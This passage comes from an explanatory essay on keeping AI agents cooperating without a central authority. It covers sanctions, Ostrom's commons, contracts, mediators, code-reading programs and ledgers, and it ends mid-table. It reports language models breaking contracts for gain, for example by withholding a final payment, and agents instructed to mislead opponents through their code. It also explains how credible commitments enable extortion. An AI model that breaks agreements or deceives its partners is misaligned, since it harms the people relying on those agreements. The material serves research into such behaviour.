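People may also accept punishment voluntarily. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose before each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, 93 per cent were in it, and nearly all of them were contributing most of their tokens. The few players left in the other group contributed almost nothing.

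Letting participants choose whether to join a sanctioning group partly solves the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing. Newcomers to the group mostly cooperated, so the members who were willing to punish had to do so less and less often. Joining also involved some consent, since newcomers knew they might face sanctions.

But each group's pot paid out only to that group's members, so defectors outside the sanctioning group got nothing from its members' contributions. Agents at separate docks might sort themselves this way. If they all use a single dock, an agent that declines to join the sanctioning group still benefits from its members' restraint. The players also gave up nothing to change groups, while a firm might have to give up its best customer to join a market where more agents cooperate.

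### Self-governed commons

Outside the laboratory, communities have kept up shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied many such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Her cases suggest that communities organise punishment more than they rely on people to punish spontaneously.

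Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took turns to draw water from a canal. A farmer near the end of a turn would have liked to keep the water longer, but the next farmer was usually waiting for it, so monitoring took almost no effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Second-order free riding was less of a problem in both places because the person who watched for violations gained something by doing so.

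Ostrom listed eight conditions that characterised the long-lived commons. Firms at a dock could meet them in the following ways.

| Ostrom's condition | At the loading dock |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of the firms whose agents may book |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in line with benefits | Booking limits based on each firm's number of lorries |
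| Most users can take part in changing the rules | The firms vote on the limits |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Agents check bookings against arrivals |
| Graduated sanctions | A lost slot at first, then a week's exclusion |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Someone rules on whether a lorry really broke down |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Competition law permits the arrangement |
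| In larger systems, several layers of organisation | Each dock sets its own rules within those of the port |

The mild first sanctions allow for mistakes and emergencies. This matters for separately built agents, which may break a rule because of a faulty update. The sanctions also show an offender that others have noticed, and reassure everyone else that the rules are still in force.

A small group of firms could meet all eight of Ostrom's conditions. An open market would have trouble with the first, clear boundaries, because excluding an agent has little effect if it can return under a new name. Ostrom's villagers had lived beside one another for generations and could not easily leave or change their names. The third condition, that members can help change the rules, is also harder to meet, because changing a rule for software agents requires their owners or developers to agree.

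These communities were not entirely free of central authority either. Some employed guards or ran their own courts, and the seventh condition concerns governments that could have overruled them. Ostrom did not claim that her conditions were necessary for success. She also drew them largely from surviving commons, so her list cannot show how often communities that meet the conditions fail anyway.

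### Disagreement about a fair share

In the basic game, everyone has the same endowment and benefits equally, so equal contributions are an obvious standard. Agents that serve different principals rarely have one.

Suppose each token in the pot returns 0.5 to two of the four members and 0.3 to the other two. Its total return is still 1.6. If everyone contributes all 20 tokens, the first two finish with 40 each and the other two with 24. The members who benefit less may think it fairer for everyone to finish with the same amount. If those two contributed about 8.6 tokens each while the others still gave 20, each member would finish with about 28.6, but the group's total earnings would fall from 128 to about 114.

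Suppose a member that benefits less contributes 9 tokens. That is slightly more than its share by its own standard, but 11 too few by the standard of equal contributions. If another member punishes it, the two may retaliate against each other, like the firms that disagreed about reserve slots.

Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening studied peer punishment in *Normative Conflict and Feuds* (2012), using a public goods game in which players could answer punishment with more punishment. When more than one rule of conduct seemed reasonable, punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud. The possibility of a feud sustained contributions, but the losses from feuding cancelled out the gains from the extra cooperation.

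Unequal groups don't always fall into feuds, and can find a standard for what each member should contribute. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2013), Reuben and Riedl gave some members larger endowments or larger benefits than others. Contributions drifted towards zero in all types of group without punishment, and rose with it. Different members settled at different contribution levels, which the groups enforced, but these standards did not equalise earnings. However, punishment in this experiment did not set off the chains of retaliation that Nikiforakis and colleagues allowed.

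Communication does not always lead groups to choose the most productive rule. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative Conflict and the Limits of Self-Governance in Heterogeneous Populations*, let players reward one another and communicate from time to time. Groups of identical members achieved the highest possible total earnings. Almost every group whose members benefited unequally also agreed on a rule, but most chose one that made earnings more equal at the expense of the total, or compromised between the two aims. In the example above, the difference between the most productive rule and the most equal one is 14 tokens per round.

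People also disagree about what deserves punishment. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* describes a game in which one player could steal from another, who could then pay to punish the first player. Players in the United States rarely punished a partner who hadn't stolen. Players in India punished thieves and non-thieves at similar rates, as long as the theft didn't leave the victim with less than the thief. An agent that learned what one population punishes could badly mispredict what another will punish.

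Differences between agents might be easier to spot than differences between people, since developers can publish their agents' rules. But publishing the rules will not settle a dispute in which each principal benefits from a different one. An agent that argues convincingly for its principal's preferred rule may even prolong the dispute.

### A shared source of rules

In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that scattered individuals can enforce rules without a central enforcer if they share a public way of deciding what counts as a violation. Their model has one seller and two buyers, who can punish the seller only by refusing to buy. Each buyer has its own idea of what is wrongful, and the seller is deterred only if both refuse.

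At the dock, suppose the haulier's agent can gain 3 by delivering the manufacturer's parts late to fit in another customer. If a customer boycotts the haulier for a week, the haulier loses 2 and the customer pays 1 extra to use another haulier. The haulier still comes out 1 ahead after one boycott, but a second would leave it 1 behind.

The supplier wasn't harmed, but it has a reason to join a boycott at a loss if it expects the manufacturer to do the same when the supplier is the victim, and if failing to help now would end that arrangement. It also has to expect the manufacturer to join the present boycott, since otherwise it would lose 1 without deterring anyone. If the contract only promised delivery on Tuesday and the lorry arrived at ten in the evening, each may doubt that the other regards this as a violation and will join the boycott.

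A shared source of rules removes the doubt. If it states that deliveries after six o'clock are late, each customer knows how the other will classify a delivery. They needn't agree with every rule, as long as each finds the protection it gets worth the boycotts it has to join. Hadfield and Weingast argue that legal rules tend to be public, general, clear and stable because these qualities help people predict how others will judge a new case.

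The reply works better against the problem of rival standards than against second-order free riding. If there are only two buyers, each knows that a boycott will fail unless it joins, but among a thousand, one that keeps buying makes almost no difference, so someone would have to keep track of who joined. Free riding stops being a problem when an agent loses nothing by refusing, as when it defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that will defect anyway.

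Rules also don't establish facts. The customers may agree that ten o'clock is late but disagree about when the lorry arrived or whether an accident had closed the motorway. To settle such questions, a source would have to examine evidence and issue verdicts, more like a court.

A body that could judge agents but not sanction them would not be a central authority in the full sense, because no agent would have to obey it. Medieval Iceland similarly had a lawspeaker who recited the laws at a yearly assembly and courts that gave judgments, but no executive to enforce them. The winning party and its supporters had to enforce the judgments themselves.

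In practice, the source could become nearly as powerful as a central authority. If every potential partner acts on its verdicts, an agent it rules against cannot trade, even if that agent never accepted its rules. Users can abandon the source if it becomes biased, but no agent has a reason to switch alone, because a boycott works only if others recognise the same violations. The source can therefore be somewhat biased before its users leave together. Its similarity to a central authority depends more on whether agents can use another source than on its formal powers.

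Agents from different developers have no general system of this kind yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* lists research that the foundation would like to fund, including infrastructure for decentralised enforcement of norms by third parties and ways to reduce the waste from sanctions.

### Punishment by language-model agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment to language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6. In the sanctioning group, an agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another member or to give that member 1. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round. The table compares people with four of the nine model versions tested.

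| | Average contribution out of 20 | Choice of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The models trained for extended reasoning, o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less than the two conventional ones. In its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where no sanctions existed. The conventional models never contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time.

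GPT-4o almost always joined a sanctioning group but hardly ever punished, so its contributions probably reflect its general disposition more than fear of sanctions. Unlike the human players, every model preferred rewards to punishment. Rewards are an expensive way to deter defection in this game. In a group of seven, an agent that withholds a token gains 0.77. The other members can cancel that gain by spending 0.26 on punishment, but offsetting it with rewards costs them 0.77, and they have to keep paying for as long as the agent cooperates.

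Punishing didn't guarantee good results either. The version of o3-mini with the most reasoning had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, and its agents averaged 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if all had defected. This result came from a single run. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the comparison between reasoning and conventional models may not hold for current systems.

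Language models can carry out a punishment strategy when their instructions contain one. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave eight Llama-3-70B agents strategies for a game in which diners split the bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Some agents were second-order free riders, who always cooperated but never punished. "Moralists" punished defectors and anyone who failed to punish. "Reluctant cooperators" defected until someone punished them. After each meal, a formula made agents likely to copy strategies that had earned more.

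When the prompts gave no figures for the losses from punishment, the reluctant cooperators took over. When the stated loss was 1 for the punisher and 3 or 6 for the target, strategies that punished spread instead. This agrees with an older mathematical model in which punishing non-punishers sustains cooperation. But there were only six runs, and the experimenters supplied both the strategies and the rule for copying them, so the results don't show whether agents would choose to become moralists if their owners had to pay for it.

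*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models that could punish but had no instructions to do so. Teo used Herrmann and colleagues' game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the human benchmark Teo gives, final-round contributions rise from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens when punishment is available. The models' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

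At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Unlike people, the models showed almost no sign of revenge, since the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it dealt out in the next. This should make feuds less likely, but it doesn't help cooperators who are punished in the first place.

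These results are weak evidence about AI agents in general because they come from a working draft by one researcher and from a single family of models, all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Teo warns that the pattern of who got punished was unstable across model sizes and wordings. When the software couldn't interpret a reply, it counted the reply as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

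The comparison with people also exaggerates the gap. Without punishment, the models already contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens out of 20 in the last round, so none could have gained more than 12. The effect on people varies with the setting. Punishment raised their contributions by 15 tokens in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups and by about 10 in their changing ones, but produced no gain in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied.

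In some cases, the wording of the sanction mattered more than its presence. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the sanction "punishment" and 5.9 when it called it "points". The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no sanction.

The prompts may also explain why the threat had so little effect. Teo's appendix reproduces the contribution prompts, and none mentions a punishment stage. If the models saw only these prompts, they could at best have inferred the threat from a drop in their earnings. Fehr and Gächter's students, by contrast, knew the punishment rules before they first contributed.

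## Binding agreements without a court

Repeated dealings, public records and punishment by peers leave an agent worse off later if it defects now. They have little effect on an agent that its owner starts for a single purchase and then shuts down. Such an agent could still cooperate if it could bind itself beforehand. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible on its own, because an agent raises its payoff by 1 by breaking it, whatever its partner does. The promise becomes credible if the agent can change its own payoffs, hand its choice to a third party, or show its partner the code that will make the choice.

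### Contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give the example of a contract under which a defector pays its partner 1.5 units. With the dock's payoffs, the game becomes:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First agent defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better either way, so both agents get 2 if they sign. They get 1 each if they refuse, so both prefer to sign. Any payment above 1 has this effect.

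A contract can also allow for differences between the agents. If the purchasing agent would get 5 by defecting against a cooperator, the payment it owes for defecting has to exceed 3. But, as noted earlier, the pair does better if the purchasing agent takes the extra slot and pays the other agent for it. A contract can enforce that payment too, and if the price is 2.5, each agent ends up with 2.5.

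Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts that one agent proposes and any other agent can veto. They proved that, in a very wide class of games, every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats achieves the highest possible total payoff, provided that everyone sees what happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. The proposer can keep nearly all of the gain, though. At the dock, it could add a signing fee of just under 1, which leaves its partner with slightly more than the 1 it would get by refusing. The guarantee of the highest total no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals.

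The contract must take effect only if both agents sign. If only the selling agent promises to pay 1.5 if it defects, it will cooperate, but the purchasing agent can defect and get 3. Each agent would therefore rather have the other make the promise. More elaborate one-sided promises don't solve this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each agent commits to unilaterally cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

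### Mediators

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates its choice, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one delegates. The table shows the first agent's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
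| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that delegates to the mediator never gets less than it would by defecting, and it gets more if its partner delegates too. Unlike the contract, this arrangement involves no payments. The mediator also needs no power over agents that don't delegate to it.

Larger groups are harder to mediate. In the public goods game, four agents each have ten units and the pot doubles. If the mediator contributes only when all four delegate, an agent that stays out finishes with 10 instead of 20, so each has a reason to delegate. But a single unconditional defector then leaves everyone with 10. If the mediator contributes whenever at least three delegate, the group can tolerate one defector. The three delegating agents then finish with 15 each and the one that stays out finishes with 25, so a rational agent would prefer to be the one that stays out.

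Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can both sustain cooperation among rational agents. But they point out that it is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse them and then defect, so neither guarantees cooperation. An agent that expects its partner to refuse gains nothing by signing. In their tests with language models, contracts and mediators produced more cooperation than repetition or reputation.

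### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents can also cooperate without payments or third parties if each lets the other read its program before they act. The simplest such program cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both agents use it, both get 2. An agent that switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this solution to papers from 1984 and 1988. Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called their stable outcomes program equilibria.

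Exact matching is of little use to agents from different developers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs will defect if their code differs by a single comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Developers could all copy the same short program, but they would first have to agree on its exact text, and anyone who updated it alone would lose everyone else's cooperation.

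*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces matching with proof. A program searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other.

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
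2. The logical system in which the programs search can establish step 1 by itself. It can therefore prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a system that can prove such a sentence about a statement can also prove the statement.
4. So a proof that both cooperate exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

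The two programs don't need to share any code. A partner can't exploit them either, because a proof that the partner cooperates exists only if it does. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but the result still holds if the programs can search through long enough proofs.

Another approach is for each program to simulate the other before acting. If both always did this, neither would ever finish, so Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its partner's program, with itself as the partner, and copies the result. With ε at 0.1, a chain of simulations ends after ten program runs on average, and two such programs always cooperate.

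ε must not be too high, because a defector benefits from the unconditional cooperation. With the dock's payoffs, a defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is above 1/2, this is more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. For a defector that would get 5 instead of 3, the limit is 1/4.

With three agents, each simulation may have to run two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calculates that each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the tenth level of simulations alone would contain about 360.

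Oesterheld shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other, which is encouraging for developers who choose different methods. But small differences in settings can still prevent it. One proof-based program is designed to avoid cooperating with agents that would cooperate with anybody, so it requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 95 per cent and the partner is a simulation-based program with ε at 0.1, the partner would defect against the unconditional defector only 90 per cent of the time. The proof-based program therefore defects, and its partner copies it nine times out of ten, even though both developers wanted cooperation.

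Even short programs of this kind are hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that programs expected to defect against each other sometimes cooperate, and vice versa, and lists ten open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled one of these problems, which concerned what happens when two particular proof-searching programs meet.

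Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about their partners, such as which family of models a partner belongs to. If programs learn nothing about each other, they are playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both defect. In experiments on this game, more information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where more successful programs spread.

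### Agents that run on neural networks

Most current AI agents make decisions using neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters rather than a few lines of code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network cannot usefully read another. The parameters have no readable structure, different sets of them can produce the same behaviour, and feeding one network's parameters into another takes too much computation. Proving what such a network will do is even harder.

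Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to interpret each other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read strategies well enough to do this. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names gave no hints, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

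This accuracy might be enough for cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates when it predicts that its partner will and defects otherwise, and its prediction is right with probability *a* whether the partner cooperates or defects. The partner gets 2*a* on average by cooperating and 3 − 2*a* by defecting, so it does at least as well by cooperating if *a* is at least 3/4. If defecting against a cooperator earned it 5 instead of 3, *a* would have to be at least 5/6.

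However, nobody wrote those 239 programs to fool a language model. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to mislead opponents through their code. These agents did not do much better than their opponents, but all of them used the same model, Kimi K2. A more capable model might succeed in deceiving a weaker one.

A partner also has to know that the code it has read is the code that will run, since a developer could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Verifying this requires secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, as with the registered agents discussed earlier. The published program is not binding if a language model can override it at the last moment.

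### Tests of contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In one game, agents ate apples that grew only while a nearby river was clean, but they earned nothing for cleaning it. A contract let the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead of it to let it through.

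In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts achieved the highest possible total in groups of every size. Agents without contracts did much worse, as did agents that could only give each other gifts. In the more complex games, agents struggled to learn which contracts were worth accepting, so Christoffersen and colleagues had them practise under random contracts before learning to propose and accept their own. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller in nearly all the complex games.

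These results show that selfish learners can find good contracts when the contracts are certain to take effect. The researchers designed each type of contract in advance, so the agents only had to choose the size of the payment. The software also changed the agents' rewards directly, so the agents could not break a contract.

Language models do break contracts when nothing stops them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol supply contracts lasting eleven simulated weeks and told them to maximise their own gains. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models were the first to violate the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically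 because it withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods.

Violations were just as common when the contract was easy to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain them. Telling the models not to be the first to break the contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the violation rate to between 3 and 13 per cent. This is consistent with the theory of repeated games, but it also means a principal can largely determine whether its agent keeps a contract by changing a sentence in the prompt.

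*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared agreements that execute themselves with looser ones. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of red and blue squares, and each had coins for only one colour. On some boards, neither could reach the goal without the other's coins. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but could break those promises.

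| Kind of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Written as code that transfers coins automatically | 79% |
| Left in ordinary language for another model to interpret | 46% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code, but both kinds usually left out some squares the players needed. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough. The result therefore reflects how models rely on a contract as much as how well the contract executes. Wyse and colleagues used six models that were not the most capable of 2026, and ran most of them only once on each board.

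Automatic execution has a drawback when agents negotiate badly, because code will carry out a bad agreement that a party could have walked away from had it been informal. In negotiation tests by Sajja and colleagues, 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. None of the contracts included clauses for contingencies such as a missed delivery unless the researchers prompted for them.

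If an agreement can be renegotiated and one party has to invest before the other does anything, the second party can demand better terms once the first has spent its money. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that contracts with renegotiable options did not prevent this in a one-round game.

### Smart contracts and deposits

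A smart contract could collect the 1.5 units from a defector without a court. It is a program on a shared ledger that holds money and pays it out according to its code. At the dock, each agent could deposit 1.5 units before the round. Afterwards, the program would compare the bookings with the firms' needs and either return each deposit or send it to the other agent, and neither firm could stop the transfer.

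The deposit has to be larger if cheating may go unnoticed. An agent that gains *g* by cheating, and loses its deposit *D* with probability *p*, has no reason to cheat if

*p* × *D* ≥ *g*, or *D* ≥ *g*/*p*.

An agent that gains 1 by breaking the agreement must deposit at least 2 if the others detect half of all violations, and at least 10 if they detect a tenth. At the lower detection rate, a haulier that gains 4 from an extra slot would have to deposit at least 40. If honest agents sometimes lose their deposits by mistake, with probability *q*, then *p* − *q* replaces the detection probability *p*, as in the condition for sanctions derived earlier.

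Locking up a deposit costs an agent money even if it always gets the deposit back. At 1 per cent per round, a deposit of 40 costs 0.4 per round, while mutual cooperation at the dock is worth only 1 more per round than mutual defection. Poor detection makes cooperation less worthwhile because it calls for a larger deposit, which a small firm may be unable to raise.

A deposit works even on an agent whose owner may shut it down after one purchase, because the money is already in the program and can be forfeited if the agent breaks the agreement.

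### Keeping a ledger without one keeper

A smart contract is only as reliable as its ledger. If the haulier's computer kept the only copy, the haulier could delete an unfavourable entry. If each firm keeps its own copy, the firms have to agree on what the ledger contains even when some computers fail or send different messages to different recipients. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, and call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether through malice or malfunction.

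A network generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones, which may fail or lie in any way. Suppose a late message looks the same as one that nobody sent. Because *f* participants may never reply, the network must be able to decide without waiting for *f* of the replies. But the missing replies may be from honest participants that are merely slow, so as many as *f* of the replies received may be from Byzantine participants. The honest replies must outnumber those, which requires more than 3*f* participants.

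1. Out of *n* participants, *f* may never reply. An honest participant must therefore be able to decide after hearing from *n* − *f*.
2. But the silent ones may be honest and merely slow. In that case, *f* of those it has heard from may be lying.
3. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies. They outnumber the *f* false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

The manufacturer, the supplier and the haulier would need a fourth participant to tolerate one faulty computer. A hundred participants could tolerate 33. These limits hold only if nobody can join under several names, so public blockchains give influence in proportion to money at stake or computing power.

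Independent development can help here, because separately written software is less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. If all four computers ran the same software, one bug could make them all fail together.

The classical theory divides participants into correct and faulty ones, which is awkward when they belong to different owners. In a backup service whose members store one another's files, every member might be tempted to discard other people's files to save space. If they all did, far more than a third would count as faulty. A purely economic analysis assumes that everyone pursues their own interest, so a single broken machine might make it fail.

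*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer et al., 2005) combines the two approaches in a model with three types of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything. Altruistic ones follow the protocol even if they would gain by departing from it. Rational ones follow it only if that serves their own interest. A protocol must therefore work despite a limited number of Byzantine participants and give rational participants no reason to depart from it. One of the paper's techniques is to make a dishonest reply take at least as much effort to send as an honest one.

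The unconditional defectors discussed earlier would count as Byzantine. In a large anonymous population, nearly everybody ended up defecting when just 1 per cent were unconditional defectors. A ledger can tolerate almost a third of its participants being Byzantine because participants have known identities and can refuse to serve anyone who breaks the protocol. But this tolerance only keeps the ledger consistent, and doesn't make the agents that use it cooperate in anything else.

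### Facts from outside the ledger

A program on a ledger can check whether a payment was made, a digital signature is valid or a file matches a known fingerprint. If the dock's calendar is on the ledger, the program can also count bookings. But it has no information about whether a lorry arrived unless a person or device supplies it, and all the participants could agree on an entry that is false.

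If a sensor at the gate reports arrivals, whoever controls the sensor decides who loses a deposit. The firms could instead use five independent observers and go by the majority. If each observer is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. This improvement disappears if all five rely on the same camera or if one party bribes three of them.

If one agent pays another for a market report, a program can confirm that a file arrived but not that the report is any good, so a person, a panel or a language model has to judge it. Wyse and colleagues had a single model, Qwen-3-235B, decide which moves the ordinary-language contracts covered. They report that it was highly accurate, but the players had nothing to gain by misleading it outside a small board game. Companies with money at stake would care who chose the judge and wrote its instructions.

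The parties can avoid a judge by making the program release their money only when both sign. Suppose the haulier and its customer each lock up 5 units until both confirm a delivery. If the haulier fails to deliver, the customer can refuse to sign, and the haulier loses its deposit. If the haulier delivers, the customer recovers its own 5 units by signing. This seems to work without anyone establishing whether the delivery happened, but either party can destroy the other's money by refusing to sign.

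### Commitment as a threat

The customer can use that power for extortion by refusing to sign unless the haulier pays it 4 units. This threat isn't credible alone, because the customer recovers 5 units by signing. But the customer could put another 6 units into a second program that destroys them if the customer signs before receiving the payment. Signing without the payment would then recover 5 but lose 6, so the threat becomes credible. The haulier loses 4 if it pays and 5 if it doesn't, so it pays, even though it delivered on time.

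Agents can make similar threats when their programs read each other's code. One agent could publish a program that cooperates with probability 0.6 if its partner's program is certain to cooperate, and otherwise always defects. The partner gets an average of 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the first agent gets an average of 2.4. As with the folk theorem for repeated games, such programs can enforce fair or exploitative arrangements.

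An agent that expects this has a reason to commit first. If both publish the same demanding program at once, each finds that the other is not certain to cooperate, and both get a payoff of 1. Agents can protect themselves by refusing to respond to such demands, but this helps only if others know about the refusal before committing.

Contracts that need every party's signature are safer than one-sided commitments, because an agent can decline a bad offer. The protection is incomplete, since one party may already have ensured that declining would harm the others.

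### Where the authority goes

Dafoe and colleagues note that anything that changes a game's payoffs or makes a conditional commitment binding is sometimes called an institution. Each of the devices above replaces part of a court with such an institution, and each leaves some power with particular parties.

| Device | What no longer needs an authority | Who holds the remaining power |
|---|---|---|
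| Contract on a public ledger | Collecting payments | The ledger's validators, and whoever reports outside facts |
| Mediator | Punishing agents that stay away | Whoever operates the mediator |
| Programs that read each other | Judging and punishing | Whoever vouches that the published code is running |
| Ledger run by the firms themselves | Keeping the record | A group of more than two thirds of the firms, and whoever admits members |

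Validators are the participants that check a ledger's entries and add new ones. They have less power than a central authority because they cannot make an agent sign a contract. But once an agent has deposited its money, it cannot opt out of that contract. If enough validators act together, they can also delay a transaction or leave it out of the ledger.

Agents need no authority when they can check everything themselves. Two proof-based programs need no judge, provided that each knows what the other is running. Nor does a payment for a file with a known fingerprint, because any participant can confirm that the file matches. For deliveries and the quality of work, whoever supplies the data becomes the authority. Unlike a court, which can question a witness, a program can only act on the report it receives.

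Some designs for ledger-based agent economies openly reintroduce a central authority. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, describes a system in which agents lose deposits for misconduct. The system also includes an adjudication branch, enforcement agents and a "Judicial DAO", an organisation for settling disputes that runs through programs on the ledger. These bodies would do much the same work as courts and police, though only for agents that join.

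A ledger's contents ultimately depend on which software its participants choose to run. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. The code had allowed the withdrawal. The following month, most of Ethereum's participants switched to new software that reversed the withdrawal, while a minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. No court ordered the reversal, and those who disagreed could leave, but the outcome of a contract that was supposed to execute without anyone's judgement had depended on what most participants thought was fair.

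## Experiments with mixed populations of language-model agents

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all make cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium language models will reach. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by running all four mechanisms with the same models and games.

### Four mechanisms on the same games

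Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash played four social dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues count six models because Gemini played both with and without extended reasoning.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the dock's payoffs.
- In a public goods game for three players, each contributed unit returned half a unit to every player.
- In the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest while the other chooses whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps the proceeds, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.
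- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each does best by naming a dollar less than the other, so they end up with $2 each when they could have had $5.

With repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted, and each agent could then accept or refuse the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each line-up of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

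The scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a score of 0.8 therefore means an average payoff of 1.8.

| Mechanism | Average score with all models equally common | Average score after selection for higher earners |
|---|---|---|
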